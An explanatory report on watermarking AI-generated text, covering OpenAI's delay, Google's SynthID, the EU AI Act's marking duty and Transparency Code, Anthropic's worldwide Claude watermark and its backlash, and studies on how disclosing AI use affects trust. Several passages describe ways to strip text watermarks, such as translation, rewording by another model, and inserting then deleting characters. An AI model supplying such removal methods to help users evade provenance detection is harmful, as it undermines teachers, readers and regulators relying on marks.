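OpenAI responded to the *Journal* on the day of the report by updating an earlier post about images and audio. The update did not mention losing users. OpenAI wrote that its watermark was "highly accurate" and held up against local changes, but that people could defeat it by translating the text, having another model reword it, or asking ChatGPT to put a special character between every two words and then deleting those characters. The deletion changes the tokens before each word, so the detector computes the wrong seeds.

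These tricks are a good reason not to rely on a watermark against a government propaganda office, which would certainly learn them, but a weaker reason to withhold it from teachers. Aaronson, a professor, told Axios that most academic cheaters make little effort, "otherwise they'd do the work". The watermark would catch some of them even if it missed everyone who was careful.

OpenAI's treatment of images is hard to reconcile with the objection. Early in 2024 it began attaching C2PA metadata to every picture from its image model DALL·E 3. In its case study that March, it called current metadata methods "easily evaded, even by unsophisticated actors". So OpenAI was willing to release a mark that almost anyone could remove. It did have reasons to start with images. It considered fake pictures and audio more dangerous than text, and the voluntary commitments it signed at the White House in 2023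 covered only audio and visual content. These reasons explain why it started with images better than they explain why it left a finished text watermark unused for a year.

OpenAI's second objection was that a watermark could stigmatise non-native English speakers who use AI as a writing aid. A detector may not distinguish an essay that ChatGPT polished from one that it wrote. This is a serious objection to a public detector, or to a school treating every match as cheating, but a weaker one to the watermark itself, which stigmatises nobody until someone checks for it. Withholding the watermark also did not stop schools from checking for AI writing. By the spring of 2023, so many teachers wanted to use GPTZero, a classifier built by a Princeton undergraduate, that its server apparently crashed.

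OpenAI warned that even a low false positive rate would produce many false positives across large volumes of text. The number of mistakes depends on how many unmarked texts people check. If schools checked ten million essays by human writers and the detector wrongly flagged one in a thousand, 10,000 students would come under suspicion. OpenAI could have reduced that number by requiring stronger evidence or limiting who could run checks. According to the *Journal*, staff had discussed giving the detector only to educators, or to outside companies that help schools identify AI-written work.

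These objections make a fairly good case for restricting the detector and giving clear warnings, but a poor one for leaving the text unmarked. A company can mark text now and decide later who may check it, but it cannot mark an essay that a student has already copied out of ChatGPT. The risk to ChatGPT's popularity, which OpenAI did not mention, was a reason not to mark the text at all.

This doesn't prove that the commercial worry decided the matter, because a company that expected a watermark to do more harm than good would also have waited. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes how it added invisible watermarks to images in May 2026 and to audio in July, without limiting either to one region. It added them to text in October, in the EU, while still describing text watermarking as an early technology "with significant limitations".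 OpenAI therefore still had technical doubts, but released the text watermark because the law required it. The same law also applied to its competitors, which removed much of the commercial risk, so the timing fits both explanations.

### Why Google could go first

Google began watermarking text from its Gemini app and website in May 2024, three months before the *Journal*'s report. Its watermark had much the same weaknesses as OpenAI's. Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024) says that thorough rewriting or translation can greatly reduce the detector's confidence and that the method is no "silver bullet". Google still released it as one building block for better identification tools.

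Google had less to lose from watermarking because it made most of its money from advertising, while OpenAI depended heavily on ChatGPT and would have been hurt more by a drop in chatbot use. Google may also have had more to gain, since a search engine can use any method of recognising machine-written pages. These explanations are guesses. In its announcement, Google DeepMind gave the risk of misinformation and phishing as its reason.

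The lack of a public detector probably mattered more. A teacher who suspected a student of using Gemini in 2024 had no simple way to check for the watermark, so the student had little reason to switch to another chatbot. Keeping the detector private spared Google most of the conflict over false accusations, but it also denied teachers most of the benefit. Google could still improve the detector and open it to the public later.

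Google also announced its text watermark together with one for video, as part of an existing set of tools for images and audio. Most people who heard about OpenAI's watermark learned of it from a newspaper article about catching students who cheat. Google's experience therefore doesn't refute OpenAI's survey. Gemini users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings show that they didn't find watermarked text worse, but not how they would react to a prominent warning that their teachers could now identify it. Still, Google kept the watermark, so any loss of users was presumably tolerable.

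OpenAI could have used this arrangement, marking its text and keeping the detector private, at any time after its own tool was ready. By the summer of 2024, it would not have been the first to do so.

### Who marked text in late 2025

Google's example did not start a trend among its American competitors. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), in which experts grade eight leading AI companies, came out that December. Its watermarking indicator shows the following for text:

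| Company | Text marking |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Yes, SynthID |
| OpenAI | No, still researching alternatives |
| Anthropic | None found |
| Meta | None found |
| xAI | None found |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud | Yes, under a Chinese national standard |

The Future of Life Institute based its "yes" for the three Chinese companies on a 2025 national standard that requires explicit labels on AI-generated content and specifies their placement, wording and size. Unlike a statistical watermark, such a label is visible without a detector, and a user can usually delete it from text easily. The "yes" also reflects what the standard required of the companies, which may differ from what their products did.

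Google still restricted its text detector to approved journalists, media professionals and researchers, who had to join a waitlist. It had widened access to image detection, however. In November 2025, *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* (Kohli and Richardson, 2025) announced that anyone could use the app to check whether Google's AI had made or edited an image.

"None found" doesn't prove that a company had no watermark, since a company can mark text without announcing it. But as far as customers could tell, Claude, Grok and Meta's models were unmarked, like the rival in OpenAI's 2023 survey question. A ChatGPT user who wanted to avoid a watermark could have switched to one of them.

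## What happened when the EU required AI text to be marked?

In 2026, EU law began to remove the option of switching to an unmarked chatbot. Article 50(2) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires providers to make AI-generated content detectable by machine. It applies to any provider that serves the EU market, so OpenAI and its main competitors became subject to it at the same time. Anthropic chose to watermark Claude's text worldwide, while OpenAI limited its default watermark to ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, in the EU.

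### What Article 50(2) requires

The clause requires the output of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to be "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". A company therefore can't comply by marking its text without letting anyone check for the mark. The technical solution also has to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, which roughly means that it should work, make few mistakes, survive ordinary changes to the content, and fit with other companies' tools.

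Providers have to meet these four requirements only "as far as this is technically feasible", and they may take into account the limits of each type of content, the cost of implementation and the state of the art. These qualifiers appear in the sentence about the quality of the mark, but not in the sentence that requires a mark. On a plain reading, a provider can therefore use cost to defend a weak watermark but not the lack of one. Lost customers also don't fit easily under "costs of implementation", which suggests engineering and computing. OpenAI probably could not have used its 2023 survey to avoid the duty.

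Some systems are exempt. 凤凰网's *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists two exceptions: systems that only assist with editing and don't substantially change the user's input, and systems that the law authorises to detect or prevent crime. A spelling checker would presumably qualify for the first exception, but a chatbot that rewrites an essay would not.

The duty began on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* explains that systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. The day before that deadline, Jonniaux (2026) told French readers in *AI Act* that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude would have to sign everything they produced from the next day. This was a little too broad because the duty has exceptions, and some of these companies had started marking text well before then.

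*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. Some Chinese reports put the maximum at 7%, but 凤凰网 points out that they confused the marking duty with the Act's prohibitions, which carry heavier fines. One of those prohibitions, a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, also took effect on 2 December.

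National authorities can do more than impose fines. Poland's AI enforcement office, which opened on 28 October and which 凤凰网 describes as the first such national body in the EU to be complete, can inspect companies, order them to correct violations and order them to stop using a system. A company might prefer to pay the fine if it expected a watermark to cost it more than 3% of its revenue, but a large provider that openly refused to mark its text would also be putting its European business at risk.

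### What the Transparency Code adds

Engineers can't tell what to build from words like "effective" and "robust", so the Commission's AI Office appointed six independent experts to write the Transparency Code, a set of practical measures for complying with Article 50. The work began in September 2025 and involved more than 187 participants from industry, universities, civil society and governments. The Commission published the final text on 10 June 2026.

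Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must meet the legal duty either way. Regulators will judge signatories mainly by whether they follow the Code, which is more predictable than arguing about what counts as robust. However, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues warn in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the law.

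In the Code, "will" marks measures that signatories must carry out, while "encouraged" and "may" mark optional ones. For example, signatories "will" put an invisible watermark in text from the systems they offer in the EU. The Code only encourages model developers to build the watermark into the model, which would make compliance easier for other businesses that use the model in their own products.

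Images, audio and video need two layers of marking, signed metadata and a watermark, because neither meets all the legal requirements alone. Plain text needs only a watermark because it cannot carry metadata. Text in a file format that can hold metadata needs both.

Providers have to watermark plain text only if it is longer than 200 tokens. Detection is less reliable at that length than in very long texts. The law firm Freshfields notes that this threshold was new in the final version. Since 200 tokens is about 150 words, a provider may leave many emails, product reviews and social media posts unmarked. Aaronson had hoped in 2022 that watermarks would expose mass-produced blog comments, but many of those would also be too short.

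A provider could also keep a log of everything its model writes and compare suspicious texts with it. Logging wouldn't affect the model's choice of words, so it would avoid the complaint that watermarks spoil good writing. The Code mentions logging as potentially suitable for text, but only as a supplement to the watermark. Storing everyone's output creates a privacy problem, and providers that do it must limit how long they keep the records and give users control over what goes into them.

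Signatories must offer a free detector for their marks. The public should normally be able to use it if they may come across the content, but the Code makes an exception for watermarks in plain text. Because these are less reliable and the results could mislead people, providers may limit the detector to verified experts with a legitimate need, including regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations and civil society groups. Providers are supposed to lift the restriction once better detectors become standard. Under the Code, OpenAI's worry about false accusations can therefore justify restricting the detector but not leaving the text unmarked.

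It may be hard to show that a company's watermark is too weak. Under the Code, companies can rely on their own documented tests, which regulators may review, until recognised benchmarks emerge. A company could make a weak watermark look good for some time by choosing easy test passages.

### Who signed

About 190 organisations had signed the Code by the end of July, roughly half of them small and new companies, according to the European Commission. By 18 November, 266 had signed. These totals overstate how many AI developers signed, because they include organisations that signed only the separate section for those that publish AI-generated content, such as the jeweller Bulgari and the National Bank of Romania. The section for providers had 103 signatories.

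Most of the large American developers signed the section for providers, as did the French company Mistral. Amazon, Apple and Elon Musk's xAI were not on the November list, and neither were the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot.

| Company | Signed as a provider by 18 November | Text marking |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Supported Claude models, worldwide |
| OpenAI | Yes | ChatGPT and Codex in the EU; optional for developers elsewhere |
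| Google | Yes | SynthID on most AI-generated text |
| Meta, Microsoft, Mistral | Yes | Committed to it under the Code |
| xAI, Amazon, Apple | No | Same legal duty in the EU, without the Code |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot | No | Same legal duty in the EU, without the Code |

Google probably had to change the least. It had been watermarking text in the Gemini app since 2024, and Information Age, a publication of the Australian Computer Society, reported in August that Google already used SynthID on most of its AI-generated text. Meta, Microsoft and Mistral promised to watermark text in the EU when they signed, but their signatures don't show which method they use, whether it works, or whether they also mark text elsewhere.

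A company that didn't sign must still obey Article 50(2) if it offers a system in the EU, and it must demonstrate compliance some other way. Its absence from the list therefore doesn't prove that its text is unmarked. China's labelling standard already covers DeepSeek and Alibaba, but its labels are easy to delete and might not meet the EU's requirement for robust marks. Claude's text carries Anthropic's watermark even when customers use Claude through Amazon's cloud service, so Amazon's absence from the list doesn't affect it.

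### Worldwide or only in the EU

Anthropic applies its watermark wherever it offers Claude. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the chatbot, the coding tool Claude Code and the API, which developers use to build Claude into their own software. The watermark also applies to customers who use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg told its clients there was "no way to turn it off".

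In its August post, Anthropic gave a practical reason for marking text worldwide rather than defending it on principle. It said it lacked "a durable way to scope it by region" and would continue to evaluate other approaches. If it finds a way to limit marking to the EU, it may do so. Teachers and readers in other countries therefore can't count on the watermark staying, and customers who dislike it have some reason to hope it will be removed there.

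In August, OpenAI said it planned to extend its marks to text, but did not explain how or when. It announced its own text watermark on 5 October, and eligible ChatGPT and Codex users on every plan in the EU were due to start receiving watermarked text over the following weeks. As Rijo notes, OpenAI did not say what makes output eligible. The company wrote that it was "not making text watermarking a global default at launch", and that starting in one region gave it room to learn from real use.

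Developers who use OpenAI's API can turn on the watermark for some models in any country, but it is off by default. OpenAI was also working with cloud companies to offer the same option for its models on their services. OpenAI says the option lets customers decide how watermarking fits their legal obligations.

The API may be why Anthropic found it hard to limit the watermark by region, though Anthropic hasn't said so. For example, a travel company in Canada might use Claude to write hotel descriptions for readers in Spain. Anthropic would see a request from Canada and might not know where the text would be read. Marking all text avoids this problem. OpenAI instead asks the customer, who is more likely to know who the readers are.

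OpenAI's approach also leaves more of the compliance work to its business customers. Barnes & Thornburg warns that a business that builds a model into its own branded product may count as a provider under the AI Act. If the business uses Claude, the text already has a watermark, although the business still has to check its other duties. If it uses OpenAI's API, it has to know about the law and turn the watermark on. Large companies with lawyers will probably manage this, but a small start-up could easily miss it. The Code encourages marking at the level of the model but doesn't require it, so OpenAI's default appears to be compatible with the Code.

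OpenAI's approach leaves a gap for readers in the EU. If someone in Brazil writes a fake review with ChatGPT and posts it on a German website, the text will normally have no OpenAI watermark, even if it is long enough to need one in the EU. The equivalent text from Claude would have one. The advantage of OpenAI's approach is that business customers with no European readers can avoid a feature they don't want.

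Anthropic's worldwide coverage also has a gap. For six older models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, the watermark may be unreliable when a developer changes certain settings, such as temperature, which controls how readily the model picks less likely words. A developer who wants unmarked text could therefore use one of these models and change the temperature, but the text might still be watermarked, and the developer would have to give up the newest models.

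### Who can use the detectors

Neither company lets the general public check text for its watermark. OpenAI considers applications from researchers and expert organisations case by case. Abu-Fadel (2026) observes in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* that a newsroom could qualify. OpenAI's detector reports only whether it found an OpenAI watermark and does not identify the user or reveal the conversation.

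Anthropic's detector is nominally open to a wider range of organisations. Its private preview is available to eligible regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups. Some businesses can also use it to check their own Claude output if the AI Act requires them to. Anthropic plans to expand access over time.

A teacher can't check an essay for Claude's watermark unless the school applies for access and Anthropic approves. This gives students less reason to switch to another chatbot, as was the case with Google's watermark in 2024. If the companies later open their detectors to everyone, users might react more strongly than they did in 2026.

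### The August backlash

News of Claude's watermark spread in the second week of August, and Anthropic published its longer explanation on the 14th. People objected in dozens of online posts, and some users talked of cancelling their subscriptions. Within days, developers released tools for removing the watermark. Anthropic said that cancellations had not risen.

The website AI World described paying users' reaction as mostly negative. Some people liked the idea in principle, while others felt they had bought a product that now tagged their work. On r/ClaudeAI, a Reddit forum for Claude users, people were less outraged than doubtful that the watermark would survive a rewrite. Some users gave the watermark as another reason to run open models on their own computers. Part of the dispute was about writing quality. 404 Media described Anthropic as "changing how its AI writes altogether", while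 *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reported that experts rejected the claim that watermarks degrade AI writing.

This is good evidence that some customers were angry, but poor evidence of how many. People who feel strongly about a change are more likely to post about it than people who don't mind it. Four interviews can help explain why a person might leave, but can't show how common that is. A user who announces a cancellation may also change their mind, or already have wanted to leave for another reason.

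Anthropic has much better information, since it can count cancellations. It also has an obvious interest in reporting that customers stayed, and outsiders can't check its figures. But inventing such a statement would be risky. If the statement is true, there was no large and immediate loss of subscribers. Suppose 5% of subscribers cancel in a normal month. If an extra 3% left because of the watermark, cancellations would rise to 8%, and Anthropic would almost certainly notice. If one extra subscriber in a thousand left, the rate would rise to only 5.1%, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

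The number of cancellations in August also may not reflect all the lost business. Subscribers might use Claude less without cancelling, or wait for an annual plan to run out. Potential customers might choose another chatbot. A business that pays per token can move some of its work to another provider without closing its account.

### Were any Claude models marked yet?

The protests probably began before Claude's text had a watermark. On 14 August, Anthropic wrote that "future Claude models" would generate watermarked text and it would add the watermark to older models over the coming months. This implies that the models people were using at the time didn't have it.

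Some news coverage gave a different impression. The Next Web's headline, *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*, suggested that the marking had already begun, and someone who read only that could easily have thought that Claude's answers had changed that week. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) explained more precisely that the policy applied to models launched in the EU after 2 August.

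Anthropic's list of marked models has no launch dates and does not show which model was marked first. Claude Opus 5.5 is a plausible candidate, because Anthropic had promised to mark every model launched from 2 August onwards and the system card for Opus 5.5 (the safety report that accompanies a new model) is from September. Anthropic could also have marked an older model first.

If this order of events is right, the people who cancelled in August were reacting to an announcement, since Claude's writing hadn't changed yet. Their objection could still be sincere, because a person can reasonably refuse to pay for a product that will soon mark their text. But Anthropic's statement about cancellations described how customers reacted before they had used a marked model. Using one might have made them less worried, since the watermark is invisible, though some might have become more worried if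 a school or employer had used a detector on their work.

Because of the timing, developers of removal tools could have tested them on other watermarked text, but probably not on text with Claude's own watermark, so any early claim of success deserves some suspicion. Some of the suggested methods were also meant for a different kind of watermark. AI World repeated a point from the technology site The Register that turning text into a picture and reading it back with software would defeat any mark that relies on special characters. Claude's watermark is in the choice of words, which this process doesn't change. A tool that has another model reword the whole text is much more likely to work.

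The Code does little to stop such tools. Signatories promise not to sell or advertise products whose purpose is to remove marks, but this doesn't bind independent developers who haven't signed. An ordinary chatbot can also reword a text, even though it wasn't designed to remove marks. Signatories must forbid tampering in their terms of use or documentation, but this rule covers only metadata, so it doesn't apply to a user who rewords a watermarked essay.

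### What had changed by December

Anthropic extended its watermark to older models during the autumn. An earlier version of its list of models showed incomplete marking for four of them and gave 10 November as the date by which Amazon's cloud service would finish adding the watermark to several others. By early December the list had 19 models, all with text watermarks when customers used them directly through Anthropic. Only the oldest, Claude Opus 3, lacked a watermark on other companies' cloud services.

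A customer who disliked the watermark in August could therefore have kept using an older Claude model for a few months, but this had become much harder by December. If the watermark drives customers away, some may have left in the autumn, well after Anthropic said that cancellations had not risen.

OpenAI scheduled its European rollout for before the December deadline. Outside the EU, ChatGPT's text remained unmarked by default. OpenAI also planned to release textGrain as open source, which would let smaller providers use it without designing their own watermark.

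When the transition ended on 2 December, the EU had yet to complete its common technical standards for marking and for making detectors work together, 凤凰网 reported. In some situations, companies didn't know exactly what standard they would have to meet. A regulator could easily identify a provider that had no watermark, but would find it harder to show that a particular watermark fell short.

### Was the 2023 survey right?

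The backlash does not refute OpenAI's survey, in which nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said only that they would use it less. OpenAI also ran the survey three years before the backlash, and Claude's customers in 2026 may have used Claude for other things, such as programming, where the watermark matters less.

The survey question also described a different competitive situation, in which ChatGPT marked its text and a competitor did not. Several of Anthropic's large competitors had signed the Code, so a Claude user who left in August for an unmarked chatbot might have gained only a few months without a watermark. Anthropic could also tell customers that the law required the change. Users might be less forgiving of a company that appeared to have a choice, as OpenAI would have in the survey question.

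The episode is better evidence against exaggerated reports of the survey. Some news sites reported that 30% of users would leave. If that had been right, and Claude's customers had felt the same way, Anthropic should have seen a large rise in cancellations as soon as people heard about the watermark, but it reported no such rise. Anthropic could still have a smaller or slower loss, and a company with more students among its customers could have a larger one.

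After OpenAI's announcement, the market outside the EU came closer to the situation in the survey question, but with the companies' positions reversed. An American customer could choose between Claude, which marks its text, and ChatGPT, which by default does not. In the EU, both companies had committed to marking. Comparing the two regions makes it possible to estimate the effect.

Suppose that, after both rollouts, Claude's revenue grew 4 percentage points faster than ChatGPT's in the EU but only 1 point faster in the United States. The 3-point difference would be a rough estimate of the revenue growth Claude lost by marking text where ChatGPT didn't. A new model or a price cut would affect the estimate only if it mattered more in one region than in the other. Advertising or a large business contract could still distort the result, and the estimate would be too low if many customers didn't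 know about the watermark. Anthropic and OpenAI each have their own customers' figures, but an outsider would need both sets.

OpenAI's decision to mark text only in the EU is weaker evidence about users, because doubts about the technology could explain it just as well as a fear of losing customers. If many developers outside the EU turn on the watermark in OpenAI's API without a legal duty to do so, then at least some businesses see marked text as an advantage.

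## Who gains and who is harmed when AI text is marked?

People objected to Claude's watermark in August 2026 for different reasons. Monash Lens' *It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiency* quotes a Reddit user who had given Claude "the instructions, context, decisions, and countless refinements" and saw it as just the tool. Another commenter thought the only reason to oppose watermarks was "to lie to people".

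A perfect detector would report exactly what the AI contributed. The first user would probably welcome it, because it would confirm how much of the work was theirs. A student who had ChatGPT write an essay against the rules would like it even less than the real one. That student fears that the teacher will learn something the teacher has every right to know, so the objection has no moral weight. Objections do carry weight when they are about errors, which a perfect detector would eliminate.

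Some people who have deceived no one would still object to a perfect detector, because they don't think readers are entitled to know which tools a writer used. James Padolsey, who wrote an interactive guide to text watermarks, makes this argument in a passage that Gruber (2026) quotes. People treat a sum the same whether it came from a brain or a calculator, and Padolsey thinks that suspicion of AI writing places "a moral premium" on difficulty. But teachers forbid calculators in some exams to find out what pupils can do alone. Whether readers are entitled to know depends on what they are relying on, so a client who paid for a journalist's own writing has a stronger claim than someone reading a parking notice.

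### What honest users object to

A watermark doesn't show whose ideas a text contains. Monash Lens gives the example of a researcher who isn't a native English speaker and asks Claude to put their own ideas into fluent English. The resulting paper would carry the same mark as a list of productivity tips that Claude wrote unaided. Axios raised a similar problem for press officers who draft a statement themselves and have Claude clean it up or translate it.

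Edwards (2026), in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?*, replies that third parties' assumptions about a mark are a problem of social norms, and that Anthropic has been open about what its mark means. She advises anyone whose reputation a Claude watermark would destroy to avoid using Claude even for part of the work. A novelist can follow this advice fairly easily, but the researcher may have to choose between weaker English and an expensive human translator, so the objection is stronger for people who depend on Claude.

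A writer who never used AI might also be flagged for quoting someone who did. Reece (2026) passes on this worry from Gruber but suspects that a short quotation has too few words to matter. The arithmetic for the green-list scheme mostly supports him. If 80% of the tokens in marked text are green, a 100-token quotation in an otherwise human text of 1,000 tokens would give a z of about 1.9, below the 2.3 needed for a false positive rate of 1%. A 200-token quotation would give about 3.8, so the text would be flagged. A teacher can avoid this mistake by removing long quotations before checking.

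False accusations can also come from chance. United Nations University points out that unmarked human writing is less likely to match a watermark by chance than people might expect, because watermarked text is a small part of everything a model could plausibly write. This holds for a good key and a strict cutoff, but some keys do worse. When few texts are marked, false matches can also make up a large share of the flagged texts, even if the error rate is low.

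A school may also infer too much from a correct match. Edwards compares a watermark to the record of a car's registered keeper, who may not have been driving when an accident happened. She worries that platforms will treat a mark, or even the lack of one, as a sign that content is fraudulent or untrue. According to a UK parliamentary briefing she cites, no major platform had begun filtering content by watermark in 2026.

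Some users accused Anthropic of surveillance. Anthropic answers that nothing in the watermark or its key would let anyone recover information about the user, their organisation or their chats. This is a good answer to the fear that someone could trace a text back to an account. But if a text already has a name on it, a match still suggests that its author used Claude, which the author may have wanted to keep private, for example because their employer forbids it. That is much less than a conversation log would reveal. The provider also decides who may check for the mark, and Anthropic's list of eligible organisations includes the police.

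### Must a writing tool serve only its user?

Gruber accepts that a model must balance quality against speed and cost, because he benefits from all three, but he objects on principle to sacrificing quality for provenance, which mainly benefits other people. He also argues that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing, so "He leaped at the chance" differs slightly from "He jumped at the opportunity". 404 Media quotes the journalism academic Jeff Jarvis, who accuses Anthropic of treating words as "fungible". The technology writer Siegler adds that the watermark alters even answers that users never meant to use outside the chat.

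Two of Gruber's friends replied that an AI's output was never writing. Six Colors distinguishes writing from merely generating text, and Bitsplitting's *AI Can’t Adulterate its Own Writing* argues that there has to be actual writing before anyone can pervert it. This reply is fairly weak, because someone who asks Claude for a letter to a landlord can care about its exact wording, whatever the process is called.

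A better reply to Gruber is that an unmarked model already chooses between "leaped" and "jumped" at random, so a watermark that uses a two-competitor tournament would only replace one random choice with another. His principle is also stricter than the one people apply to most products. Drivers get little from number plates but pay for them because other people have an interest in identifying cars. A company would have to weigh any noticeable harm to the wording against the benefit to others, but if the harm is close to zero, it isn't a good enough reason to refuse a watermark that the benefit goes to other people.

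Siegler is right that a watermark protects nobody when an answer stays in the chat, but the provider can't know in advance which answers will stay there and can't add the watermark later.

### What everyone else gains

Teachers gain evidence that doesn't depend on guessing from a student's style, if their school can use the detector. A client who has paid for human work gains a way to check it, if an eligible organisation will run the test. A professional writer at 9to5Mac supports marking as a reader, because AI labels would help him avoid wasting time on AI-written articles.

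Academic publishers may gain something too, though The Scholarly Kitchen (2026) expects the watermark to make AI text only "somewhat easier to identify". It also notes that nobody knows in advance how much rewriting would remove the mark. This uncertainty could discourage some careless cheats, because a student without a detector can't tell whether an edited essay still carries the mark.

Honest human authors could also benefit from marking. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes how readers on Amazon can suspect any book when they have no way to verify its origin. Watermarks could reduce this suspicion if they exposed enough AI-written books to make readers trust the rest more, though they can't prove that a person wrote any particular book.

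Victims of fraud probably gain the least. Many scam messages are shorter than the Transparency Code's 200-token threshold, and a scammer can choose an unmarked model. Victims also have no detector, though an email service with access to one could check longer messages. Even then, a watermark wouldn't show whether a message is true, and visible warnings might backfire. In an experiment reported by The Debrief, 433 people rated social media posts on health and food safety, with or without a notice that AI had generated them. The notice made true posts less credible and often made false ones more credible.

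More generally, Edwards expects ordinary people to go along with marks that companies add automatically, while the unscrupulous evade them.

### How much trust does a writer lose?

Watermarks might bother honest users because readers think less of people who use AI. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann tested this in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, summarised in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025). Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less. Saying that AI had only proofread the work, or that a human had reviewed it, did not eliminate the loss of trust. Trust fell most when somebody else exposed the AI use. The researchers' paper, *The transparency dilemma*, attributes the loss partly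 to a feeling that using AI is not a legitimate way to do the work. The loss was smaller among people who view technology favourably, but it did not disappear.

Creative writing also gets lower ratings when readers learn that AI was involved. Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* describes 16 experiments with 27,000 participants between March 2023 and June 2024, in which ratings fell by 6.2% on average, even for identical text. Nothing the researchers tried, including describing the work as a collaboration between a person and an AI, reliably reduced this effect.

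The amount of AI use that readers are told about also affects their trust. Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, showed 261 people in Japan four texts each. Participants rated the supposed author before and after being told what share of the text AI had generated or edited. AI had written all the texts, and the researchers assigned the shares, from 0% to 100%, at random. Trust fell as the share rose. On a scale from −18 to +18, it fell about 2 points more for friendly letters and similar messages than for news reports, manuals and encyclopedia entries. People who knew more about AI were more tolerant.

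The participants' comments show that some readers had reasons beyond prejudice. One said that even a little AI in an apology letter made them doubt its sincerity. Part of an apology's value is the effort behind it, so learning that a machine wrote it is a relevant reason to value it less. Thinking less of someone for using AI to write an accurate manual is harder to justify. Participants considered the use of AI appropriate or merely assistive in 183 of the 929 comments analysed, and 68% of these 183 concerned texts with less than half AI content.

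Other experiments found a much smaller penalty. In *Penalizing Transparency?*, Cheong, Guo and colleagues (2025) had 1,970 people read the same human-written news article but varied the author's photograph and biography. Some readers also saw a note saying that AI tools had assisted the author. The note lowered ratings by less than 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, or under 2.5% of its range, and the penalty did not differ significantly by the author's race or gender. This is mildly reassuring about stigma, but the experiment didn't include authors who wrote in a second language, the group OpenAI was worried about. Non-native speakers could also be penalized more in total, even at the same penalty per text, if they need AI more often.

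News readers don't seem to react consistently to AI labels. *When news is “written by artificial intelligence”*, a systematic review, found no uniform penalty for AI-written news across the studies it could compare. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), trust was about the same with a one-line disclosure as with none, but a detailed disclosure lowered it by about 8% for lifestyle articles. *Man vs. machine*, an experiment in eleven countries, found that readers of research blogs did not distrust text they knew was AI-written.

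In *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency*, Purcell, Jakesch and colleagues (2025) used a game with real money to measure trust. One player wrote a message asking another to send points, each worth 10 cents. Any points sent were tripled, and the writer decided how many to return, so sending them required trust. Some writers had help from AI, and some recipients knew it. Across two experiments with 1,637 people, AI assistance had little or no effect on trust, whether or not the recipient knew. Writers with AI help gained about the same trust in less time. These were single exchanges between strangers, and a friend or an employer might care more about the use of AI.

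Together, the experiments show that disclosure often harms a writer, with effects ranging from almost nothing to the loss of about a fifth of the reader's trust. The harm seems larger when readers are judging the person than when they mainly want information. Some of the largest figures come from people rating how much they would trust somebody, and these ratings may exaggerate how much disclosure would change what they do with their own money.

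### Why honest users resist marking

The penalty gives honest writers a reason to stay silent. Suppose disclosing AI use costs a writer *d* in trust, exposure by someone else costs *e*, and the chance of exposure is *q*. A writer who thinks only of reputation will stay silent as long as

*q* × *e* < *d*

If being exposed for using AI harms a writer one and a half times as much as disclosing it, staying silent does less harm on average unless the chance of exposure is above two in three. That chance is normally far lower when only approved organisations can use the detectors. A watermark with restricted detection therefore does little to encourage disclosure, though it still gives writers reason to worry about being exposed.

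A detector could make people look deceptive when they saw no need to mention using AI. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) cites a survey of 777 researchers, which suggests that some don't disclose AI use because they consider it appropriate or see AI tools as normal. *What Shapes Writers' Decisions to Disclose AI Use?* (2025) notes that many writers don't yet disclose it.

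The watermark also takes away writers' chance to explain, because a detector reports only a match. A writer who discloses AI use can say that Claude only translated the text, and this sometimes helps. In an experiment described in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, readers rated human-written abstracts edited by AI highest for clarity, and disclosure settled their suspicions and increased trust. Nakano's participants judged light use of AI more kindly than heavy use, but a watermark can't reliably distinguish the two, so readers may judge a light user as harshly as a heavy one.

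This problem might shrink as AI writing becomes normal. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites research on the "Replicant Effect", in which readers distrust AI text in places where they believe only some of the content is AI-generated. If nearly all business letters carried a mark, readers could infer little about the sender from it.

### Can a different design satisfy both sides?

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that watermarks have spread slowly because providers, platforms and users want different things. The barriers they identify are the risk of losing business to competitors, disputes over who controls the detector, and problems with attributing a text. They also name a benefit that a provider can keep for itself, which is that a working watermark lets it filter AI text out of the data it uses to train new models. This gives the provider a reason to mark text, but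 no reason to let outsiders detect the mark.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have so far kept their text detectors for approved organisations and experts. The provider pays to review applications and run the tests. Restricting access keeps suspicious colleagues and strangers from testing users' writing, while journalists and researchers can still investigate. But ordinary readers can't check text for themselves, and neither can a small school that never applies. An approved university can also misread a match just as easily as a parent can.

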